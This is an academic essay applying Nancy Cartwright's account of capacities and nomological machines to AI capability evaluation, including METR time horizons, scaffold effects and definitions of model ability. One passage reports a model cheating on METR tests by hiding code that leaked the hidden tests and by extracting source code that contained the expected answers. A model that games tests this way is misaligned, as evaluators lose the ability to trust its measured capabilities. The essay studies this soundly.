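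The argument in *Causal powers* is better. There Cartwright lets her opponents treat a theory as a mere instrument, a recipe for getting from some capacity-free facts to others. For two charged bodies, the recipe is to write down the masses, charges and distance, look up the gravitational and electrical contributions, add them, and read off the acceleration. Nobody following it has to believe in powers. But the recipe is reliable only under four assumptions:

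- Each power is present exactly when some capacity-free feature is.
- Nothing interferes with a power once it is present and triggered.
- There is a rule for combining all the contributions.
- Nothing else affects the outcome.

Outside a toy world, at least one of these often fails. People can often see that something will interfere, so they don't make the prediction. But "this will interfere with that" is already a claim about capacities, so her opponents can't use it in the recipe.

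Cartwright's favourite illustration is a cartoon pencil sharpener by Rube Goldberg that is set off by flying a kite. The kite string runs through two pulleys and lifts the door of a cage of moths. The moths fly out and eat flannel on a scale, and after several more steps a knife sharpens the pencil. To predict that flying the kite will sharpen the pencil, we have to know that the pulleys can lift the door. We could list signs that they can, such as nylon wheels, oiled slides and a light bamboo door, but no such list guarantees that they can.

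This is good evidence that people would predict less well if they gave up words like "pull" and "interfere". It is weaker evidence that capacities are basic parts of the world, because a critic can say that people learned what interferes with pulleys by watching pulleys. Anyone who only wants to carry a result from one set-up to another doesn't need to settle that dispute.

### Psillos on evidence for capacities

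Cartwright and Psillos disagree about how much behaviour people would need to see to learn about a capacity. Cartwright had written that one good case can reveal a capacity. Psillos (2003), in *Cartwright's Realist Toil*, compares a single finding to a single sighting of a UFO. On his view, we credit aspirin with a capacity because headaches regularly go away after people take it.

He argues that if Cartwright insists on single displays, she has three unattractive options. She could say that aspirin's capacity is just the ordinary claim that aspirin relieves headaches, other things being equal, but then capacities add nothing. She could rely on a method for inferring a stable capacity from one display, but she would have to explain what it is. Or she could allow capacities that things never display, but then it's hard to rule out that a stone has a hidden capacity to rise when dropped.

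Psillos also describes someone who takes a steroid and runs fast just once. The runner doesn't have the capacity to run fast, although the steroid may have a stable capacity to make people run fast. So it can be a mistake to credit a real success to the most obvious component.

In her reply in *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (edited by Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008), Cartwright admits it was a "gross exaggeration" to say that the best evidence that one thing can cause another is that it does. She now says that a single case is good evidence only for someone who already supposes that the cause acts from a stable capacity. This is a large concession, because people usually want to find out whether the capacity is stable.

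Cartwright has a stronger argument when she says that Psillos confuses the exercise of a capacity with the behaviour that usually accompanies it. A massive body always attracts other bodies, and physicists have many tests for this attraction even when nothing accelerates towards the body.

Psillos's other main worry is about prediction. Cartwright had written that a capacity alone never settles what a system can do, because that also depends on the setting. But then any behaviour seems compatible with the capacity, and we can explain away any failure by saying that something interfered. Psillos imagines taking an aspirin while his daughter screams with colic, and the headache persists. We could say that the screaming has a capacity to cause aspirin-resistant headaches, or a capacity to block aspirin, and we could go on inventing such capacities indefinitely.

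Cartwright answers that prediction is possible as long as there are rules for how capacities combine or how they respond to circumstances. Such rules exist for charge and gravity, so her answer works for them. Nobody has such a rule for aspirin and screaming children, so Psillos's complaint seems fair in that case.

Glennan (1997), in *Capacities, universality and singularity*, argues that capacities belong to individual things, which can exercise them only in certain contexts, and that the structure of those things usually explains them. If he is right, a capacity may disappear when the structure changes. For example, a kite rigged with pulleys to sharpen pencils loses that capacity when someone removes a pulley. Cartwright agrees that many capacities depend on an underlying structure, so calling a capacity "stable" can only mean that it persists across some range of changes.

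### What a known capacity lets someone predict

Cartwright says in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'* that if we know a cause makes the same contribution across the settings we care about, we can predict whether adding it will raise or lower the outcome, compared with what the outcome would otherwise have been. That comparison is with the new situation, including any side effects of introducing the cause, but without the cause's own contribution. It is easy to compare instead with the situation before anyone intervened, which may be quite different.

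Her example is a school policy in California. Randomized trials in Tennessee had shown that smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut its class sizes almost in half, and scores hardly improved. On the widely accepted account, small classes did help, but the state made the change within about a year and needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, so the quality of both fell. If the smaller classes added five points and the worse teaching and facilities took away five, a prediction that small classes would make a positive contribution would be correct even though scores did not rise.

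Psillos's worry applies to this account too, since scores might equally have stayed flat because small classes have no stable capacity to raise them. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need separate evidence of how far teaching quality fell and how much that lowers scores.

To predict the size of an outcome, we need to know what all the major causes present contribute, not just the capacity of one of them, and how those contributions combine. We also need some assurance that nothing unsystematic will interfere. Cartwright says people typically demand all this of an engineering design but can't expect it for policies on crime, education or public health.

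Some causes don't have a stable capacity. John Stuart Mill, who called capacities "tendencies", thought that reasoning from them worked in physics and political economy but not in chemistry. A cause may help in one place only because of how it combines with everything else there, and a trial showing that it worked there can't rule this out. Cartwright thinks researchers usually need at least an outline of a theory of the other causes and how they combine before they can claim a stable capacity. She adds that nobody has a good systematic account of what should count as evidence for such a claim.

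## A capability test described as a nomological machine

To get a repeatable score, an evaluator has to keep many things fixed, including the tasks, the tools and the pass criterion. Cartwright's account of regularities seems to suit this case well, though *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* is about physics and economics, and no published work appears to apply it to AI tests at length. Some practical writing on evaluation makes similar points. Anthropic's engineers treat the scaffold and the model as being tested together, and Gringras and Salahshoor describe a capability claim without its settings as a claim about a testing configuration.

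METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the time horizon, one of the best-known AI measurements. It describes its procedure in enough detail to compare with Cartwright's definition of a nomological machine.

### From task times to a time horizon

METR proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

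METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for the task suite METR used until November 2026. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours counts as a two-hour task.

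Next METR combines the model with a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Epoch AI, in *METR Time Horizons*, describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the results using the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, then

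$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.6, the model has about a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which matter more to anyone who needs the work to be right most of the time.

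*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. The paper estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

If METR followed the procedure it had published for the earlier suite, the result means that the strongest public model should pass about half the tasks in METR's November 2026 set that would take a skilled newcomer to the project about 27 hours. These would be mostly software tasks, and the model would work within token and time limits, in a scaffold that METR chose and adjusted. Reviewers would deal with suspected cheating before the result was final. Shortening the result to "AI can now do 27 hours of work" leaves out these conditions. The comparison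 is with a newcomer because METR's contractors, like its agents, know much less about a project than the people who normally work on it.

The human times behind the scale are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon might really be about four hours or 23. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the 27-hour figure depends heavily on judgements of how long a person would need.

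The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast horizons grow. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate, and he couldn't test whether stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, which is one likely source of such an error.

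### Part by part

| Cartwright's definition | METR's test |
| --- | --- |
| Components | Model weights, scaffold, tools, the task's files, the scoring program |
| Stable enough capacities | The weights stay the same between runs, and the tools work the same way each time |
| Arrangement | The scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer environment and returns the output, up to a token and time limit; the program then scores the result |
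| Shielding | Isolated environment, self-contained task, clear goal, automatic scoring, no bystanders or opponents |
| Repeated operation | Six runs on each of many tasks |
| Regular behaviour | Success becomes less likely as the human time rises, roughly along the fitted curve |

The scoring program is the least obvious component of the machine. It belongs inside because METR's regularity is about success, and a different scorer can turn the same code from a success into a failure. If the regularity were only about what code the model writes, the scorer would be an instrument outside the machine, just as an astronomer's telescope is outside the solar system it observes.

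Much of the shielding is invisible to people who read the score. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, repairs faulty tasks, adjusts the scaffold to remove "spurious failures" and checks that the model had enough tokens. These steps are sensible, but someone has to decide which failures to attribute to the model. METR can reasonably discard a run if a server crashes halfway through a task, but a company whose servers often crash might want to know how the agent handles crashes.

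In the same chapter, Cartwright calls scientific models blueprints for nomological machines, but says they are usually too abstract to build from. METR's published procedure is a fairly good blueprint by this standard, though anyone following it would still have to choose a scaffold for each model and decide what to adjust.

The comparison fits less well when the model cheats. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR says the measurement depends heavily on how it detects and treats such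 attempts.

A planet follows Kepler's ellipse only when it is shielded from other bodies. In METR's test, the disturbance was cheating by the model, which is one of the test's own components, so better shielding from outside influences wouldn't have prevented it. An evaluator can treat cheating as a failure of shielding and discard those runs, or treat it as part of the model's behavior and count them as failures or even passes. These choices give different horizons, and none of them is simply a mistake. METR also thinks that the scaffold's prompts can influence how much a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't purely a fact about the model.

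### When a program can't do the scoring

The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, although METR placed recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

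Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports. The suite contains only a few of them, so METR expects that establishing a trend will remain difficult. In its original time-horizon paper, METR had found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, it found that they also do substantially worse when they are scored holistically instead of algorithmically.

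This is roughly what we would expect from Cartwright's account, since METR can draw a clean curve where it has a well-shielded arrangement and can't where it doesn't. But the models may also be better at tasks where a program can check the answer, because, as Newsroom America notes, developers can train them more easily on those tasks. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need both a program and a human judge to score the same work. If the judge rejects work that the program passed, part of the gap comes from the scoring.

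### One curve, many different tasks

Repeated operation is the part of Cartwright's account that capability tests fit least well. In her examples, the same process happens repeatedly, or many things of one kind go through it once each, like seeds germinating. A suite of software tasks is much more mixed. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most tasks near its horizon, "a 50% chance" was a poor description of what would happen.

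One way to make a capability test fit the description of a nomological machine is to count the choice of task as part of the machine. The machine then operates by picking a task from the suite and running the agent on it. Anyone with the suite can repeat this as often as they like, and it gives a steady success rate. However, that rate is specific to the suite's mixture of tasks. Changing the mixture changes the machine, even if the model and the scaffold stay the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimated horizons of the same models changed. METR attributes this mainly to the different tasks and to random noise between runs.

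The reported number also depends on the statistical analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

Even within a fixed suite, the tasks on the curve differ in more than length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises roughly as METR assumes elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

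A regularity this rough can still be useful. Cartwright, for example, counts her old bicycle as a nomological machine. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally (the 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours), but she still revised her forecasts because of it.

### The argument from deterministic software

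There is an objection to all this that Cartwright never had to face with planets or taxes. Nobody can duplicate a planet, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them exactly, and the model produces text by arithmetic. Take the weights *w*, an input *x*, and a random seed *s*, the number that settles the chance element in the model's choice of words. In principle these fix the output:

$$y = f(w, x, s).$$

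Rounding differences between computers can disturb this in practice, but engineers could remove them. The function *f* is then the same in METR's test, in a bank and in a hospital. This looks like the kind of law that Hoefer defends, true at all times and places. It also seems to be about the model alone, which makes it unclear why we need to consider arrangements.

The function exists, but it gives outputs, and a time horizon is about successes. In an agent test, the environment *E* responds to each output, and the response becomes part of the next input:

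$$x_{n+1} = \big(x_n,\; y_n,\; E(y_1,\dots,y_n)\big).$$

At the end, a grader *G* assigns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The success rate on a class of tasks is the average of *G* over those tasks and over the seeds. Of these ingredients, only *w* belongs to the model. A different environment gives *f* different inputs, a different grader can fail work that another would pass, and a different class of tasks changes which scores are averaged. The success rate can therefore change a lot while *f* stays the same.

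We can also know that *f* has a value for some input without knowing what the value is. Almost no long input in real use is identical to one from a test, and determinism doesn't guarantee that similar inputs, such as two bug reports that differ by one sentence, lead to similar outputs.

Cartwright quotes John Stuart Mill's view that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that the only difficulty is to find the description. She thinks we can expect this only where a suitable nomological machine is running. For software Mill is right, and the description is easy to find. It is the exact weights, input and seed, but that covers almost nothing beyond the run already done. A buyer wants to know about a much wider class, such as bug reports in Python projects, and *f* alone doesn't make success regular across that class. Strict laws inside Lipton's black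 box likewise don't make "blue follows green" reliable.

Cartwright could add that the computer itself is a nomological machine, and an exceptionally well-shielded one, so that even *f* depends on an arrangement. This seems true but doesn't help an evaluator much. The more useful consequence of exact copying is that it removes one source of doubt. If the same weights score differently in two set-ups, nobody has to wonder whether the model changed. When California's smaller classes failed to raise reading scores, researchers had no such assurance about the teachers. (The assurance disappears if a company updates a model without changing its name.)

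### What the result belongs to

Many people would say that a test result describes the model. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) defends a careful version of this view. It treats capability as real but imperfectly reflected in every measure, so that the truth can be a "funhouse-mirror reflection" of whatever someone measured. On this view, the 27 hours is a reading from a flawed instrument that still responds to the model's capability. A buyer could say that one model is more capable than another and expect the difference to show up in other settings. The view has some support, since the horizon often changes a lot when METR replaces only the model. But a reading supports claims about other settings only if we know how the instrument distorts, and Lewis himself thinks there is no good scale for capability, meaning one on which a unit always represents the same amount of improvement.

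A more cautious evaluator could say that the 27 hours belongs to the whole set-up. The evaluator could then claim only that this set-up produced this success rate and should do so again if someone rebuilds it. That claim is exact, and others can check it. But a software firm isn't going to install METR's tasks and scoring program, so on this view the firm would have no reason even to prefer a model with a 27-hour horizon to one with a one-hour horizon.

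The remaining possibility is that the result describes a relation between the model and its conditions, just as solubility is a property of a substance relative to a solvent and a temperature. About 36 grams of table salt will dissolve in 100 millilitres of water at room temperature, and practically none will dissolve in cooking oil. Similarly, we can think of a model as having a success rate for each set of conditions, and of one evaluation as measuring one of those rates. An evaluator can then say how often the model succeeds under stated conditions, and can vary the conditions to learn which of them matter. This fits Cartwright's view that a capacity alone doesn't settle what a system can do.

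The relational view seems the best of the three, partly because it explains the other two. Attributing the result to the set-up amounts to reporting the rate for one set of conditions. Someone who attributes it to the model is predicting that the rate changes little across the conditions people care about, or at least that the better model in one set-up is usually the better model in the next. That prediction may be right, and evaluators can test it by changing the scaffold, the tasks and the grader while keeping the weights the same. If the time horizon METR measures hardly changed, the set-up would matter little and nobody would need to mention it when reporting the result.

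## What it means to say that a model has a capability

If a model usually gets eight-digit multiplications wrong on its own but gets them right with a calculator, it is unclear whether the model can multiply. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the "range of tasks or functions that an AI system can perform", together with how competently it performs them. This definition doesn't settle the question, because it leaves open what "can" means and whether the calculator is part of the system. The glossary in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) refers instead to what a model can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions". That fits the relational view of test results better, but someone still has to decide which conditions to specify.

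### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from what they take to be the usual view among AI researchers, that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt. One failure therefore doesn't show that the ability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can tell that another person believes something untrue. A model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

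The problem with the usual view is that a model can also succeed by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will answer correctly without adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence of a less artificial case, in which BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using shallow rules, such as accepting a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises.

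They therefore add a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the test questions where the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at doing X.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the "if" part, and it doesn't require the model to have intentions. They suggest a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the problem changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces "+". The model that was told to output 57 fails because it would still output 57 if the numbers changed. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail and checks how often the rest are correct.

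This approach separates ability from willingness. After training on human preferences, models produce hate speech much less often, but the right prompt can still get it out of them. Harding and Sharadin say that the training reduced trying and left the ability alone. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found a harmless version of the same gap. Three models rarely offered non-causal solutions, such as supernatural ones, in stories and problem-solving tasks, but when researchers explicitly asked for them, the models complied in 80–87% of trials. (This check was exploratory, with only 30 trials per model.)

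Philosophers have a standard objection to analyses of this kind. If training ensured that no prompt could ever make a model attempt hate speech, "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, but we would probably say that the model can no longer produce it. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and point to a possible repair, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would typically lead to the result.

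A flaw that matters more to evaluators is that they can't use the behavioural test alone to distinguish a model that isn't trying from one that is struggling. Suppose a model attempts 100 multiplications. It gets 20 right and repeats those answers whatever the wording, but on the other 80 it gives a different wrong answer for each wording. Those 80 outputs fail the test for trying, so the evaluator discards them and the model scores 20 out of 20. Harding and Sharadin do warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they accept that evaluators may need to look inside the model.

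Their definition also gives little reason by itself to expect success in deployment, since it requires success only in *some* conditions. This is useful to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker can search for those conditions, but a firm needs the model to succeed in the firm's own conditions. For this purpose, Harding and Sharadin describe "deployment-specific" abilities, which depend on the questions, settings and variations that the model will actually meet. A model that has memorised every question it will ever face has the deployment-specific ability without the general one. A model behind a perfect content filter may be able to produce harmful text in general but not in deployment.

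### A curve instead of a score

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. We measure fragility by finding out how hard a blow the glass can take. Voudouris and colleagues think that benchmarks do roughly the equivalent of hitting the glass in a dozen arbitrary ways and reporting the percentage of blows it survived, which would be a poor way to measure fragility.

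They illustrate the problem with a cup of tea. Someone with no theory of heat dips eight makeshift indicators into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight respond, so the person records the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would get a higher number, but the number also depends on which indicators happened to be in the room. A score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same defect, because it depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include.

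What they want to measure is a function,

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

where *v* is the behaviour of interest (say, a correct answer), *π* is the set of contextual features that affect it, and *θ* stands for the properties of the system. For a capability, the relevant features in *π* are demands, such as the number of digits in a sum. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as whether the user seems to have a good reason for asking. The measurement has four steps:

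1. Define the system being measured, for example the bare model or the whole product with its filters and tools.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the context affect the behaviour.
3. Measure those features independently of how well the AI does. Otherwise "difficult" just means "whatever the AI gets wrong", which is their main complaint about latent-ability models that infer difficulty from failures.
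4. Vary the features and estimate how the probability of the behaviour changes.

A curve of this kind carries over to new settings better than an average does. Imagine a benchmark in which half the sums have two digits and half have eight. Model A gets 95% of the short sums and 30% of the long ones, while model B gets 62.5% of both, so their scores are identical. If *q*(*π*) is the share of tasks with features *π* in the place where someone will use the model, the expected success rate there is

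$$\sum_{\pi} q(\pi)\, p(v \mid \pi, \theta).$$

For a shop where nine-tenths of the sums are short, this gives 88.5% for A and 62.5% for B.

METR's time horizon is closer to this proposal than most benchmark scores, because the time humans take on a task doesn't depend on how well the AI does. But it isn't clear that human time is what makes a task hard for an AI. Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks suggests that human time is at best a rough proxy for difficulty.

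This is also the main weakness of the proposal. Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of what belongs in *π*, and they see finding one as the central scientific task. Until someone finds one, the calculation for the shop can go wrong without warning. If the two models respond differently to untidy handwriting, and the evaluator varied only the number of digits, the 88.5% could be far off.

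Demands and incentives are also hard to separate in practice. A longer task may be harder, and may also make a model more likely to stop early, so a success rate that falls with task length could reflect either. Treating abilities as dispositions doesn't solve the problem of trying. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that accounts that define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying share some of the conditional analysis's problems and add others.

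### What the word "reasoning" commits us to

Someone who hears that a model can "reason" will probably expect it to have other abilities that go with reasoning in people. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) asks what would justify using such words and compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology.

Denny Borsboom's account is the most demanding. It requires that the ability really exist and that differences in it cause the differences in test scores. Freiesleben thinks this is currently too demanding for language models, because researchers studying their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or a particular place.

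Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treat validity as a feature of what people conclude from a score or do with it. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this idea to benchmarks. They write an inference as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models, *A* the added assumptions and *I* the conclusion. One of their cases is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. So the evidence supports the conclusion that one model classifies images better than another, but gives much less support to a claim about its error rate on new images. This is the most explicit of the accounts about transfer, but Freiesleben objects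 that it offers little help in saying what "reasoning" is in the first place.

Freiesleben prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. On this account, a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a theory that links a property to other properties and to observations. In human psychology, for example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be largely independent of emotional intelligence. To apply this to AI models, researchers would write down such expectations, build tests for each ability, run many models on the tests and check whether the scores correlate as expected.

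A nomological network is a set of claims that people use to say what a word means, while a nomological machine is a set of working parts that produces regular behaviour. In METR's test, the machine includes the weights, the scaffold and the scoring program, while a network would contain statements such as "models with long time horizons also do well at debugging". If Cartwright is right, a reliable correlation of this kind needs a machine to produce it. That machine may include the way companies currently train models, in which case the correlation could disappear when their methods change, even if every test stays the same.

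The obvious objection to Freiesleben's proposal is that a network built for humans may not fit language models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared over 80 models on 37 benchmarks and found that some correlations people assume between human abilities were absent in the models. It included few large models, so it's weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need changing, but thinks that when scores conflict with theory, we should often doubt the benchmark first. This is sensible while benchmarks are poor, but it could also leave a mistaken network uncorrected for a long time.

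A more basic limitation is that the correlations hold across a population of models, while a firm usually has to decide about one model. Freiesleben partly addresses this with criterion validity, which requires checking that scores predict the outcome of interest. For example, a firm choosing a model to fill in tax forms by its reasoning score should first check whether reasoning scores predict success at that task. This check can give the firm most of what it needs to choose, even if nobody agrees on what reasoning is.

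### Coding ability and Cartwright's three marks

Cartwright's capacities differ from the abilities in Harding and Sharadin's account because she denies that a capacity claim reduces to an if–then statement about properties that don't themselves involve capacities. "Coding ability" meets none of her three marks of a capacity in exact science well: independent identification, a definite form and strength, and rules for combination.

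People mostly learn that a model can code by looking at the code it writes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses the alternative of identifying a capability with a function that researchers can find inside the model. This might work for addition, but nobody has found such a function for coding in general. METR's time horizon puts a number on how strong a capability is, but that number changes when METR changes the tasks.

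The lack of combination rules is the worst of these problems. Nobody can use separate facts about a model and a new scaffold to calculate how often the model will succeed in it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) points out that two components can together produce a capability that neither has alone, so even a complete list of what each can do may not be enough to predict what they can do together.

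So coding ability looks more like irritability than like electric charge, and it may not even be a single capacity. *Economic capacities. An ontological analysis* criticises Cartwright on similar grounds in economics, arguing that a variable has a set of potential capacities rather than one specific capacity. Finding a bug, fixing it and writing a test for the fix might likewise be separate capacities that often occur together.

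The strongest objection to using Cartwright's account here is that hardly any interesting claim about an AI model meets her standard, so evaluators can't do much with the account yet. This seems right if a claim must have all three marks before evaluators can use the account, but they can look for stable contributions without requiring the marks. They could run two models in several scaffolds and check whether the better model's advantage stays about the same. If it does, they have some reason to expect a similar advantage in the next scaffold. If the advantage reverses, they know that the model's contribution depends heavily on the scaffold around it.

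### The model with a calculator

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and count everything around it as background conditions. A calculator is then a background condition, and a model that multiplies reliably with one can multiply. Oddly, by this account, if we replace the calculator with a mathematician who answers messages, the model can do research mathematics. The test for trying excludes a prompt that already contains the answer, but it doesn't exclude the mathematician, because the mathematician's answers change with the question. Harding and Sharadin would treat very complex scaffolding as creating a new model, and they accept that the boundary is largely a matter of convention.

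Voudouris and colleagues would first ask what we are measuring. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, even though the glass and box together are sturdy. On this view, the model with a calculator is a different system from the model alone, with its own curve. But they also list the availability of tools among the contextual features that *π* might include. The model would then be one system whose success depends on whether it has a calculator. The data can be the same under either description. A company whose calculator service sometimes breaks down would want the second, because it needs to know how the model performs without the calculator.

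In Freiesleben's approach, the calculator would probably produce a mismatch between the multiplication score, which jumps, and scores for related abilities such as estimating or spotting an impossible answer, which may hardly move. That mismatch would be a reason not to infer from the multiplication score that the model has the other abilities we expect of someone good at arithmetic.

Cartwright's account describes this case most naturally. The calculator has the capacity to multiply, and it meets the three marks almost perfectly. The model's contribution includes noticing that the task needs multiplication, entering the right numbers and using the result properly.

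Evaluators can measure this contribution. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines a model's capability on a task *X* as

$$\text{Cap}(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(\mathbf{A} = a)),$$

where *X* = 1 means success and *do* means that the evaluator sets the state of the task's prerequisites instead of merely observing it. The evaluator can supply nothing, supply correct prerequisites or supply corrupted ones. Suppose a model totals invoices correctly 30% of the time by itself and 90% of the time when the evaluator supplies the correct products. Most of its failures then came from multiplying, and few from reading the invoice. Supplying wrong products would show whether the model notices when its calculator is broken.

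With real scaffolds, it is harder to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote scaffolds to help a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, with theory-of-mind tasks, which involve working out what others know and believe. Across 72 runs, the scaffolds raised its score by 0.275 on average, and the best one raised it from about 0.49 to 0.91. They helped partly because the models that built them did much of the reasoning in advance, and some scaffolds solved problems with ordinary deterministic code. The 0.91 is therefore a poor measure of what GPT-5.4-mini understands about beliefs, but the 0.49 would mislead a customer buying the model and scaffold together.

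If that customer later replaces the scaffold, neither number is a safe prediction. What the old scaffold contributed will be lost unless the new one does the same work. The small model's own contribution might carry over, or it might depend on exactly how the old scaffold presented each problem.

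## How far results move when the test set-up changes

In 2026 several researchers kept the model the same and changed the scaffold, the answer format or another part of the set-up, and scores often changed a great deal. For someone who wants to use a score elsewhere, the size of the change can matter less than whether it is the same for every model.

### Additive change and interaction

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on two scaffolds and gets these scores:

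| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 |

Model A scores higher than model B on the first scaffold but lower on the second. If the second scaffold had lowered every model's score by 20 points, B would have scored 30 and A would still have led by 10. An additive change like that would be easy to account for, because anyone who had measured the 20-point drop on one model could subtract it from every other model's first-scaffold score.

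We can write the score of model *i* on scaffold *j* as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij},$$

where *μ* is the overall average, *a* is what the model adds or takes away, *b* is what the scaffold adds or takes away, and *c* is whatever remains. If *c* is zero everywhere, subtracting a constant works. If it isn't, the model and the scaffold interact. In the table, changing scaffolds costs A 20 points and gains B five, so the two changes differ by 25 points. Without an interaction they would be equal.

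Some interactions don't change how the models rank. If B had scored 50 and 35, subtracting 20 would give the wrong score for B, but A would still be the better model on both scaffolds. Other interactions appear in some units but not in others. A scaffold that halves every score lowers a score of 60 by 30 points and a score of 20 by 10, so its effect differs between the models in points but not in ratios. Reversals are more serious because no change of units removes them.

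### Scaffolds on assistant and coding tasks

GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of its questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model took the roles of planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

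The largest change was in Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions, which was 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds from 28 points to 14. The ReAct agent also had somewhat different tools (a web browser in place of web search, and no text editor), which may explain part of the gap.

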